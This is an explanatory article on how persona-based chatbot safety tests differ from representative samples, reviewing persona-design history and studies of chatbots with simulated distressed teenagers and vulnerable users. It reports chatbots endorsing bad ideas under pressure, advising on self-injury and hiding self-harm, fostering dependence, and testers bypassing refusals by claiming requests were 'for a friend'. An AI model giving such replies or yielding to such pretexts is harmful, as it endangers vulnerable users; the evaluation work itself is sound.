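# Persona-based scenario testing versus population-representative evaluation of AI systems

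## How do persona tests and representative tests differ?

Persona tests and representative tests both examine how an AI system, such as a chatbot, responds to its users. In a persona test, researchers invent a user with a particular goal, then play that user in conversation with the system or have a language model do it. In a representative test, they sample real conversations or recruit real people so that the results hold for a larger group.

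Researchers have tested ChatGPT both ways. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one of them depressed and suicidal, and judged 53% of the chatbot's 1,200 responses to their prompts harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses real conversations to test new models before release. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers took about 1.3 million past conversations, had newer models write a new version of the next reply, and counted how often that reply was bad.

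Both kinds of test produce rates, but the rates are not comparable. CCDH wrote 60 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs and ran the set 20 times, so its 53% describes only those 60 prompts. The result shows that the chatbot can give dangerous advice to an account posing as a child's, but not how many children ever ask such questions. OpenAI's sample can be used to estimate how often failures occur, but only failures common enough to appear in it. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

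### Whether a failure can happen, and how often it does

A persona describes one fictional user's traits, circumstances, goals and way of speaking. A scenario is the situation and aim that a user brings to the system in a test. For example, CCDH's persona Bridget is a depressed girl, and a scenario has her asking about self-harm. A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. The target population is the set of people, conversations or turns (single messages) that a test is meant to support a claim about. Prevalence is the share of that population in which a failure occurs.

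Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems*, combine these pieces into one template, which is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Their example is an imaginary search engine with a chat interface. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, have shown that it can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how common they are. The amount is prevalence, the concept is stereotyping, the instances are the engine's responses and the population is typical user interactions. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the team would vastly overestimate the prevalence if it simply counted stereotypes in the red-teamers' conversations.

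A little probability makes the reason plain. Let *s* run over every situation that users bring to a system. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(*s*) × P(failure | *s*)

where P(*s*) is how often the situation arises and P(failure | *s*) is how often the system fails once it has arisen. A persona test estimates P(failure | *s*) for the few situations that its designers picked, and only as well as their prompts resemble what real users in that situation would write. It contains no information about P(*s*). Suppose a chatbot answers badly half the time when a user hints at self-harm. If one message in 10,000 contains such a hint, the resulting prevalence is 5 bad replies per 100,000 messages. If one message in 100 contains one, the prevalence is 5 per 1,000, and the persona test would have looked exactly the same.

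OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance with the company's standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9% does not estimate how often it fails in general use. The company cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

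Proving that a failure exists is easier, because one bad reply is enough. Neither method can prove that a failure does not exist, since testers may not have thought of the right persona, or the sample may have been too small. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has roughly a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI uses the same orders of magnitude to explain why it still needs red-teaming.

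### Representative of what?

Calling a test "representative" is only meaningful once the population is specified. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that "the outputs of a system" could mean all possible outputs, those that arise in typical use, or those that arise when people attack the system, and they regard each as a legitimate choice, depending on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users are likely to see should sample typical use, while someone building defences may want a sample of attacks.

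In AI testing, "representative" can describe two different kinds of sample. A usage sample consists of real conversations with a system. One well-known example is WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its makers offered people free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to collect their transcripts, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). A participant sample consists of people recruited to match the make-up of a population, such as a thousand adults with the same mix of ages, sexes and regions as their country. Many of those adults may never have used a chatbot. A usage sample excludes such people, and it may contain a lot of material from a few heavy users.

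Relying on volunteers can skew either kind of test. People who accept free access in return for their transcripts probably differ from paying customers who want to keep their conversations private. OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Ninety-nine of them hold one conversation each and get no bad replies. The other person holds 101 conversations and gets one bad reply in each. If every conversation contains 20 replies, the prevalence of failure is 1% of users, 50.5% of conversations and 2.5% of replies. All three figures are correct, but they describe different populations, and which one a researcher studies depends on whether they sample people, conversations or replies at random. If a report says only that "the failure rate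 was 2.5%", readers can't tell which unit was counted.

OpenAI's 2025 figures show the gap in real traffic, though they measure what users wrote, not the model's errors. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, it estimates 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is seven times the share of messages in the first case and five times in the second, because even a user in serious trouble writes many messages that show no sign of it.

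Heavy users also talk about different things. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports an experiment in which each participant's mix of topics was calculated before averaging across participants, so that the most talkative didn't dominate the result. Among participants who could discuss anything, the share of casual conversation and small talk rose with the amount of use. A random sample of conversations would therefore contain a larger share of small talk than the average user's conversations do.

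Some datasets let researchers measure how common something is among both conversations and people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 160 each. The donors also reported their age and gender, so researchers can measure how common something is within a group such as women under 25. Because the donors volunteered, the results may not hold for all users in each country.

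### Who the user is and what the user is doing

Researchers can choose the user and the situation separately, so a test can also place an invented user in an ordinary situation or a real user in an extreme one.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and varies the user. It gives each of 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel to several simulated users. Each simulated user follows a persona card, hidden from the chatbot under test, that describes its needs and habits; a neutral user without a card serves as the reference. In every domain except mathematics, where each simulated student opens in character, all personas for a given task and chatbot start from the same opening question and first reply, so later differences come from how the user behaves. Across 20 language models, chatbots that did well on the task did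 not necessarily meet the needs the user had expressed. A test with a single cooperative user would not have revealed this difference.

A test can also put representative people in an unrepresentative situation. For example, a research team can recruit a thousand adults who match the national population and give them all the same invented medical case. The result shows how the country's adults would fare with that case, but not how often people encounter it.

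Personas can also come from real usage logs. In *Data-driven Personas*, Zhang, Brown and Shankar (2016) started with 3.5 million clicks by 2,400 users of a data-analysis product. They divided the clicks into 39,000 sessions and clustered these into ten typical workflows, based on the share of distinct clicks that each pair of sessions had in common. They then used a statistical model to group users who mixed the workflows in similar proportions, which produced five personas. The results confirmed two of the company's existing personas and showed that two others had merged into a single type of user who did a bit of everything.

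Such grounding is far from standard in AI research. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies that used personas with language models. Some built their personas from survey answers or real chats, but most of those that used chats reworked a single existing dataset. 43% of the studies targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

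### Where the methods come from

Personas came to AI testing from software design. Don Norman, a usability researcher, recalled in *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus* (2004) that a group at Apple was already working with invented users when he arrived in 1993, though it called them something else. Alan Cooper made the method popular with his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. According to his account, quoted on the web page *Cooper: The Origin of Personas*, he saw after a few interviews that a product's users fell into three groups with different goals, tasks and skills. He invented Chuck, Cynthia and Rob to represent them.

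John Pruitt and Jonathan Grudin wanted more data behind the personas used at Microsoft. *Personas* (Pruitt and Grudin, 2003) describes starting from large market studies, filling in the most important customer segments with interviews and field visits, and footnoting each persona's traits to the research. They also weighted personas by market share. In one example, the weights are 50, 35 and 15, so a feature that the first persona loves (2 points) and the other two find somewhat useful (1 point each) scores 2 × 50 + 35 + 15 = 150. An outside firm also assembled a panel of 5,000 real users who fitted the profiles, for regular polling. *The Personas' New Clothes* (Chapman and Milham, 2006) denies that a market share can sensibly be attached to such detailed characters.

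Norman thought much of this effort unnecessary. He argued that a persona must be realistic to keep a design team focused, but need not always be accurate. In one workshop, he had a software company invent three college students on the spot, including a single mother with a full-time job and a cheerful idler. One person then played each student while colleagues designed a product for them. A persona test is nearly the same exercise, with a chatbot in place of the colleagues.

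Simulated users have a separate origin in research on spoken dialogue systems, such as the automated telephone agents of the 1990s. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed evaluating these systems with a statistical model of the caller, which chose the caller's next action *a*ᵤ from the system's last action *a*ₛ alone, with probability P(*a*ᵤ | *a*ₛ). The replies fitted that last action but often made no sense in the wider conversation. A language model can take the whole conversation and a persona into account, which makes the imitation far more fluent. Fluency does not establish that real users would behave the same way, and researchers now check for that directly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 annotated conversations between people and language models for this purpose.

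Representative tests take their logic from survey statistics. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman compared random selection with purposive selection, in which the researcher picks cases that seem typical, and strongly favoured random selection. Researchers can calculate the likely size of the error in a random sample from the sample's design, but they can't do this for hand-picked cases because the error depends on the picker's judgement, which nobody can quantify.

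### The case for each

The best argument for persona tests is that some failures are too serious to wait for. Researchers can hardly recruit suicidal 13-year-olds to see what a chatbot tells them, and a random sample may include no such child, or none that testers can identify. With a persona, testers can run the case immediately and repeat it as often as they like, with everything else held constant. They can also do this before launch, when a product has no conversations to sample. Replaying another product's logs is an imperfect substitute because, as Wallach and colleagues note, what users type depends on what the system has just told them. OpenAI, which has more real traffic than almost anyone, still rates targeted tests as better for rare and severe risks. Concrete cases also prompt people to act. Pruitt and Grudin found that "Patrick cannot use the search tool" motivated a product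 team in a way that a remark about "a subset of participants" did not.

The argument for representative tests is that most decisions about a deployed system are comparisons, which require rates. A company choosing between two versions of a model, or deciding which of two failures to fix first, gets little help from knowing that each failure can happen. A proper sample lets it estimate how often each one happens, with a margin of error. Sampling also relies less on the tester's imagination, since the situations come from users, and reviewers may notice a kind of failure that nobody had written a test for. To cover more situations, OpenAI can run more conversations through the new model without inventing more cases. After release, it can also count the same failures in real use to see how far off its forecasts were, a check that persona test results do not get.

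## How many real users does one persona stand for?

CCDH's persona Bridget appears to stand for depressed 13-year-old girls who use ChatGPT. To draw conclusions about that group, testers would need to know how many girls resemble her and in what respects. Software designers were already arguing about this problem in the 2000s. The most detailed criticism of personas came from inside Microsoft, where Christopher Chapman had counted more than 200 of them in use by 2005.

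### The shrinking share

Chapman and Milham aimed their 2006 argument at carefully researched personas, not quick sketches. It runs as follows:

1. Each trait added to a persona shrinks the share of people who match the whole description, unless everyone who matched so far also has the new trait.
2. How much the share shrinks depends on how the traits are correlated.
3. Measuring those correlations takes data on all the traits from the same people. Persona makers usually combine facts from separate studies, and Chapman and Milham knew of no persona backed by such data.
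4. Nobody can therefore say whether a persona represents a million people or none.

In symbols, the share of people who have all of the traits A₁ to A*ₖ* is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

and so on up to the last trait. Market research typically supplies P(A₂), the share of all people who have the second trait. The formula needs the share among people who already have the first.

Chapman and Milham's example is Patrick, a small-business owner whom Pruitt and Grudin had used to illustrate their method. They counted at least 21 attributes in his file, which covers topics such as his computer skills, his fears for the business and his leisure time. If each attribute is an independent yes-or-no trait that half the population has, Patrick represents 0.5²¹ of the population, or about one person in 2.1 million. That makes 134 Patricks in a United States of 281 million people. Chapman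 and Milham's point was that nobody knew any of the quantities needed to work out the true number, which they did not believe was 134.

The assumption of independence matters most. Imagine 1,000 users of a chatbot, half of whom use it late at night and half of whom talk to it about being lonely. These invented figures show three ways in which the two habits could be related:

| Relation between the habits | Both | Only late at night | Only loneliness | Neither |
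|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Usually go together | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Rarely go together | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 |

A persona with both habits stands for 250, 450 or 50 users, depending on the case. A survey that asked different people about each habit would report 50% for each in all three cases.

The range widens greatly with more traits. Suppose 50% of the population still has each of Patrick's 21 traits, but 90% of the people who match him on the traits counted so far also have the next one. He then represents 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 6% of the population, which is 17 million people instead of 134. He would represent half the country if the traits always occurred together, and nobody if any two of them never did.

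This is somewhat reassuring for persona makers, because they try to choose traits that belong together. Pruitt and Grudin describe a team that cut facts out of research reports, pinned related ones together on a wall, and wrote each character's story from these groups. But facts that are grouped together are not necessarily true of the same people.

### Random descriptions in real surveys

Two years later, Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008) tested the argument on data in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*. They treat a persona as a list of statements that must all be true of one person. For example, Kathleen, a persona published by Cooper's design firm, is 33, lives in Seattle and stays at home with two children. Researchers can turn each statement into an answer to a survey question ("33" becomes "31–40") and count the respondents who gave all of the answers.

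The team used six market-research surveys, five of PC users and one of IT administrators, with between 268 and 10,307 respondents. From each survey they generated 10,000 random descriptions of 2 to 11 traits, drawing common answers more often than rare ones to avoid biasing the results toward few matches. For each number of traits, they then looked at the 99th-percentile description, which matched more people than 99% of the others. In five of the six surveys, even this description matched no respondents once it had nine or more traits.

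Finding nobody who fits a description is weaker evidence that such people are rare when the survey is small. If 1% of a population fits the description, a random sample of 268 people will include none of them about 7% of the time. In the survey of 10,307, finding nobody suggests that the description fits fewer than about 3 people in 10,000. Among 100 million PC users, that could still be as many as 30,000 people.

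The bigger weakness is that the descriptions were random. Random descriptions can combine traits that no designer would put in the same person, so a real persona ought to match more real users. Chapman and colleagues didn't say how many more, but they suggested comparing a finished persona with random descriptions to see whether it does better than chance. That seems a reasonable minimum for anyone who presents a persona as a typical user.

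### Can data refute a fictional person?

Chapman and Milham also claimed that no evidence could disprove a persona. If a study found that Patrick's attitudes differed from those of real small-business owners, his creators could answer that Patrick was fictional. Pruitt and Grudin's team did make "sanity check" visits to users who matched a persona's main traits, to see whether the finer details fitted too. Chapman and Milham were unimpressed because nobody had said what result would count as a failure.

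This is a fair criticism of how people defend personas, but it goes too far as a claim about personas in general. "Patrick does his own accounts" cannot be false, because Patrick's creators decide what he does. But a persona becomes testable once its creators say which claims it makes about real people, such as "most small-business owners do their own accounts." The 2008 study did this for prevalence by translating traits into survey answers.

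In *Persona Cases*, Faily and Flechais (2011) replied to the charge with a method for tracing each trait to its evidence. They built a persona called Rick, an operator at a British water-treatment plant, from six interviews, each about an hour long, across four plants. Each of his 32 characteristics is set out as an argument, with the evidence, the reason it supports the characteristic, a degree of confidence and any known objections. For example, Rick thinks hackers are unlikely to reach the plant's control system because it isn't connected to a network. The evidence for this trait is operators' remarks, and its confidence level is "probably".

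The method proved useful when the company was writing a security policy. An expert objected to a ban on USB devices at plant workstations, arguing that Rick might bring letters or other documents to work. The team checked the evidence behind Rick, found that this would be atypical, and concluded that the ban would not hinder him. But they were checking Rick against the same interviews they had used to create him, and a visit to a fifth plant would have been a harder test. Six interviews also cannot establish how many operators share a trait.

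Designers can also use a persona to predict how people they have never met will behave. Pruitt and Grudin wrote screening questions to recruit participants who fitted each persona, and their colleagues spoke of "testing six Sondras". If the designers expect Sondra to get lost in a menu, but six participants who fit her persona navigate it easily, something is wrong with the persona.

Those six women presumably matched Sondra on only a handful of traits, which suggests a better way to count. If only a few traits affect the behaviour under study, Sondra stands for everyone who shares them, however much other detail her description includes. Kathleen's Volvo would then not reduce the number of people she represents. Chapman and Milham answer that nobody knows which traits matter.

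Testers can partly answer this question for a chatbot by changing one trait in a persona's messages, keeping the rest of the conversation the same, and seeing whether the replies change. But a trait may also affect what a real user would have written in the first place, which this experiment cannot detect.

### Personas that estimate nothing

Another reply is that a persona's purpose is to direct attention, so it need not estimate anything. Norman's essay *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus* describes a workshop for executives at a publisher of city guides. They invented two couples who both needed a crib: expectant parents with little money, and the baby's well-off grandparents. The couples searched so differently that the exercise exposed weaknesses in the company's guide. The number of such couples in the city didn't matter for that purpose. Norman also thought the private details in most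 personas were unnecessary, although he did require that a persona reflect the product's target group.

Chapman and Milham explicitly excluded from their criticism personas used for inspiration with no claim to validity, and the 2008 study did not examine whether personas are useful. In *Resolving Incommensurable Debates*, Floyd, Jones and Twidale (2008) complain that both camps treat persona-based design as one method that is either good or bad, when practitioners use the word for several different things. That seems right, since Norman was defending personas as prompts for the imagination while Chapman and Milham were attacking their use as data.

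In practice, people easily slide from one use to the other. Pruitt and Grudin observe that telling a team that 20% of its target users have bought cell phones may not help much, whereas "Sondra has bought a cell phone" lets everyone imagine what she will do with it. They are probably right about the psychology, but a colleague who knows only Sondra can't tell whether she represents a fifth of the users or nearly all of them. Readers of CCDH's report could likewise take Bridget for the typical depressed teenager.

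### Do more personas help?

If one detailed persona covers few people, researchers can create more of them. In *Creating More Personas Improves Representation of Demographically Diverse Populations*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2022) first reviewed 51 articles to see how many personas researchers usually create. The most common number was three, and no article had more than ten. They found no study showing that people can't cope with more.

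They then generated sets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 personas from 246 million views of a news organisation's YouTube channel. YouTube reports views by segment, such as women aged 45 to 54 in Denmark. An algorithm looked for a chosen number of viewing patterns, picked a representative segment for each and gave that segment a name, a photograph and some interests. The software also tries to estimate how many people a persona represents by querying Facebook's advertising system for the number of users who share the persona's location, gender, age and interests.

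Larger persona sets matched the audience's ages and countries better, and the match was still improving at 160 personas. Gender showed no such trend. Small sets left out whole age groups, with nobody aged 13 to 17 until there were 40 personas and nobody over 65 until there were 80. The largest proportional gain in new ages, genders and countries also came at 40, which Salminen and colleagues suggest as a benchmark for a global audience. A test of how a chatbot treats teenagers might include none if it relied on five "typical" users.

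The comparison does not settle Chapman and Milham's objection, because it checked one trait at a time. A set of personas could contain the right shares of women and pensioners even if every pensioner in it were a man. The data also count views, so people who watch many videos get more weight than people who watch few.

Language models have since made it possible to create personas with very little effort. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated 743,010 of them, covering 177 countries, to make training prompts more varied. They chose occupations independently of region because the models had otherwise produced too many Swiss watchmakers and software engineers. This avoids a stereotype, but it also removes whatever real correlation exists between where people live and what they do. The number of Swiss watchmakers in the collection is therefore not evidence of how common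 they are in Switzerland. The collection also has no equivalent of Bridget, since Doan and colleagues considered it unethical to simulate minors and included only adults.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) deliberately does not match population shares. The Google DeepMind team wants personas that span the full range of possible users, because a set that mirrors the population includes few of the rare people who may cause a product to fail. Their system writes 25 personas for a context such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A language model answers a questionnaire as each persona, and an automated search rewrites the program that generates the personas to make the answers more varied. On new questionnaires, the resulting personas were more diverse on all six measures than a random draw from 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics. However,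 this diversity was measured in a model's answers, usually along only two or three dimensions.

Paglieri and colleagues add that anyone with a set covering the whole range can later resample it to match a particular population. This requires knowing how common each combination of traits is in that population, and Chapman and Milham complained that persona makers did not know this.

### Studies that name no population

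All of these calculations require a statement of which population the personas are supposed to represent. Batzner and colleagues looked for such statements in 63 studies published at leading AI and language-processing venues between 2023 and April 2025. The largest group, 43%, targeted a "general population". Another 25% studied the users of a particular platform, such as a Reddit forum for people who keep journals. Only 8% concerned an occupation, and 5% concerned a group defined by health, such as people with diabetes.

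About half of the papers mentioned no demographic traits for their personas in the main text. Gender appeared in 25 papers and age in 19, but disability in only 5. A third of the studies reused an existing persona dataset unchanged, so their personas reflected whatever population the dataset's makers had in mind.

Even a demographically accurate persona may not behave like a real user. In 60% of the studies, the interaction was entirely constructed and unlikely to resemble real use. For example, some researchers described a person's politics by pasting survey answers into the prompt, though real users rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Batzner and colleagues therefore recommend judging separately whether the personas match the target population and whether the conversations resemble real ones.

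## How are persona tests run, and what have they found?

To run a persona test, researchers choose a vulnerability that worries them, write a persona and a scenario around it, and have a person or a language model play the user. They also need a rule for ending each conversation and a way to score the chatbot's replies. The results can depend as much on these choices as on the chatbot.

### Where the evaluator's choices enter

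The choice of scenarios can greatly change the failure rate. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. Each teenager asked each chatbot to approve two bad ideas. By Clark's count, the chatbots explicitly endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, although his tables add up to 20. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room without human contact, but none supported a manic boy's plan to try cocaine. The overall rate would have been about 90% if every proposal had been like the girl's, and about zero if every proposal had been like the boy's.

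Researchers usually choose their personas' vulnerabilities from earlier studies and news reports of serious harm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested apps that offer users a simulated friend or partner. Drawing on earlier research on such apps, it used personas of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders, as well as incels, men whose online community blames women for their lack of relationships. Choosing personas this way is sensible when looking for severe failures, but it misses any group nobody has written about yet.

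Juneja and Lomidze then had three language models write persona cards covering each user's background, personality, goals and way of speaking, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable ones. They added scenarios next because sensitive topics might never come up in free conversation. A scenario also determines how hard the user pushes. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position, and some that had first raised concerns then gave in. Pressing for a clear position made the replies easy to score, but it also means that his 32% endorsement rate applies to chatbots under pressure.

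Human players can improvise but can't hold the thousands of conversations that a language model can. However, many commercial models either refuse to write as a suicidal user or break character to give helpline numbers. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because it rarely did this. Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) chose a small Mistral model for *LLM Safety for Children* because it was "less censored". The test needs a model that will stay in the role, but a model with few restrictions may go further than a real user would.

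The rule for ending a conversation can change the failure rate even if the chatbot behaves identically. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply at every turn, whatever came before. At least one harmful reply will appear in 41% of 5-turn conversations, 65% of 10-turn conversations and 79% of 15-turn conversations. Some testers also end a conversation as soon as the chatbot fails, so they never find out whether it would have corrected itself.

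Finally, each test needs a definition of failure. Clark counted only explicit support for a bad idea, while CCDH counted any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A reply that gave dangerous information along with a warning could therefore be a failure under CCDH's definition but not under Clark's.

### Tests played by people

*Fake Friend*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes two tests, and the 53% figure comes from only one of them. In the first, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for Bridget; for Sophie, who is fixated on losing weight; and for Brad, who wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They spent up to two hours on each account, working through 20 prompts with GPT-4o, one of the models then available in ChatGPT. When the chatbot refused, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation, and found that this easily got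 around the refusals. They also accepted its offers of further help if they thought the answer might be harmful.

On these accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) drew harmful replies, including advice on self-injury, extreme dieting and drug use. The earliest examples CCDH lists came within two minutes of registration for Bridget and Brad, and within 20 minutes for Sophie.

The 53% (638 of 1,200 replies) comes from the second test, in which the researchers sent each prompt 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface (API). These prompts did not come from an account registered to a 13-year-old, and only one gives an age, though several mention school or parents. The figure therefore describes replies to isolated prompts and can't be read as the failure rate in the three teenagers' conversations.

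GPT-4o answered each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API. It gave at least one harmful reply to 36 of them, and about 89% of its 720 replies to those 36 were harmful. The other 24 prompts produced no harmful replies. Because GPT-4o mostly treated a given prompt the same way every time, the effective sample size for judging how it handles such requests is closer to 60 than to 1,200. The prompts range from requests for lethal information to a question about whether skin-picking slows healing.

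ChatGPT gave harmful replies to more prompts through the accounts than through the API. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the ordinary ChatGPT interface may explain the difference. It may also have arisen because the researchers reworded refused requests in the account conversations and had already discussed related topics there. The two tests differed in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

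OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, but did not address the findings directly. CCDH later tested GPT-5 and concluded that it gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). In the same month, OpenAI reported 91% compliance for a version of GPT-5. The two tests used different prompts and standards, so their results do not contradict each other.

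Doctors ran a more controlled test with three cases adapted from medical training: a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had experienced sexual assault and one who used drugs. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. Brewster played each teenager with each of 25 popular chatbots, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

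The scores differed sharply between general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots:

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| responded appropriately | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| recognised the need for more help | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| referred the user to a specific resource | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

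Overall, the paediatricians rated 35 of the 75 conversations (47%) fully appropriate. This average gives every chatbot equal weight, and 15 of the 25 were companions. The median general assistant had about 152 million visits a month and the median companion 1.8 million, so an average weighted by visits would probably be much closer to 83%. Even that would not be the rate for teenagers in crisis, because nobody knows how many of the visits are theirs.

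In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster cautioned that the study had not compared the chatbots with clinicians. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher who was not involved, wanted to know whether the average teenager is at risk or the examples are "extreme exceptions", which cannot be determined from three cases chosen for their severity.

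Real teenagers may also take a long time to reveal that anything is wrong. For its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers used teen accounts where the companies offered them and covered 13 mental health conditions. In single exchanges, the chatbots generally responded well when a user stated a problem outright, and they handled explicit statements about suicide much better than earlier versions had. The testers found that safeguards weakened in longer conversations, where the chatbots missed warning signs spread over several messages and got distracted by side issues. In one of these conversations, according to the report, ChatGPT advised a tester on hiding signs of self-harm instead of suggesting where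 to get help.

The testers attribute this to length, but they also varied how clearly the symptoms were presented. Their single messages were explicit, whereas in their longer conversations the symptoms emerged gradually and indirectly. The chatbots might have missed the same hints in a short conversation. Either way, a test made up of single, explicit messages would have missed these failures. Researchers need to score every turn to find out whether replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

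### SIM-VAIL: thirty kinds of user

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a persona test called SIM-VAIL, described in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. They suspected that replies that help most people can harm others by reinforcing the habits that keep an illness going. For example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a surface is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. The relief is brief, and the user learns to ask again. Such a conversation can be harmful even if no single reply breaks a safety rule.

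SIM-VAIL separates what the user suffers from and what the user wants. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, a fear of abandonment that leads people to keep testing whether others care. The six intents are:

- to have a belief confirmed;
- to get permission for a risky action;
- to get reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something;
- to form a close, dependent relationship with the chatbot;
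- to hear that symptoms are harmless;
- to have suffering or an extreme state admired.

Combining them gives 30 kinds of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays each one, following a short set of written instructions that forbid it to ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. This makes the test very different from CCDH's, in which many prompts were direct requests for dangerous information.

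Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots: two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and one of Llama. The team ran every combination three times, for a total of 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations and 6,367 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. The analysis focuses on 13 dimensions that three psychiatrists on the team picked in advance, such as reinforcing harmful beliefs, enabling risky actions and encouraging dependence. One of the 13, "concerning behaviour", served as the overall measure of risk. SIM-VAIL's main results are therefore average scores, with no equivalent of CCDH's 53%.

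Risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Among the intents, it was highest when users wanted admiration or emotional dependence and lowest when they wanted reassurance. But the effect of each factor depended on the other. Users with OCD generally drew safe replies, except when they sought dependence or permission for something risky. Concerning replies were especially likely when depressed users wanted admiration, when manic users wanted to hear that their symptoms were harmless, and when users with psychosis wanted dependence. A test that gave each vulnerability only one intent could have ranked the vulnerabilities quite differently.

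Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models were safer than older ones except in the Grok family. Both Grok models scored close to the others with OCD users but far worse with manic users. GPT-4o did worse when users wanted admiration or permission for risky actions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest on dependence and admiration. A company that looked only at average scores would not know which of these problems to fix.

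These differences are unlikely to be chance variation between runs, since the team's statistical tests compare them with the variation among the three repeats. The same 30 texts would probably produce similar differences if someone ran them again. But each kind of user comes from a single text, so a depressed user written by someone else might get different replies.

Risk also tended to rise during conversations, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk that stayed low, risk that climbed gradually, risk that jumped early and stayed high, and risk that rose and then fell. A test that stops at the first bad reply would miss the last pattern.

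### How far to trust SIM-VAIL

The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail. One text tells the model to push the chatbot toward agreeing that nothing will improve, and many state that the goal is to test whether it gives in. A real depressed person may say similar things but usually isn't trying to extract a bad answer within ten turns. Replies could therefore get worse over a conversation partly because the simulated user kept pressing. The study shows that a determined user can lead chatbots in this direction without making an openly forbidden request, but it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go the same way.

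The stopping rule makes the rise harder to interpret. Conversations ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had committed a violation or that the test was complete. At least half had ended by the eighth turn. Suppose the chance of a violation were the same at every turn and each conversation stopped at its first violation. Average risk would stay flat when measured by turn number. But if researchers rescaled all the conversations to the same length, the violations would line up at the end, and risk would appear to rise.

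Weilnhammer and colleagues report 8,060 residual degrees of freedom for their test of the overall trend in risk. That number should be smaller than the number of observations, but the data contain only 6,367 turns. They may have put conversations on a common time scale for this test, as they did to sort them into the four patterns. A rise in risk is plausible and fits what Common Sense Media's testers saw, but the estimate of its exact size may be unreliable.

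Weilnhammer, the study's first author, was the clinical psychiatrist who checked the scoring on a random 15% of the conversations, and he had also helped choose the 13 dimensions. A check by a clinician from outside the team would have been more independent. The team also had Grok 4 write deliberately safe and deliberately dangerous replies, which the judge separated almost perfectly. That is reassuring, but these were extreme cases, and it is harder to judge whether a warm reply helps or harms.

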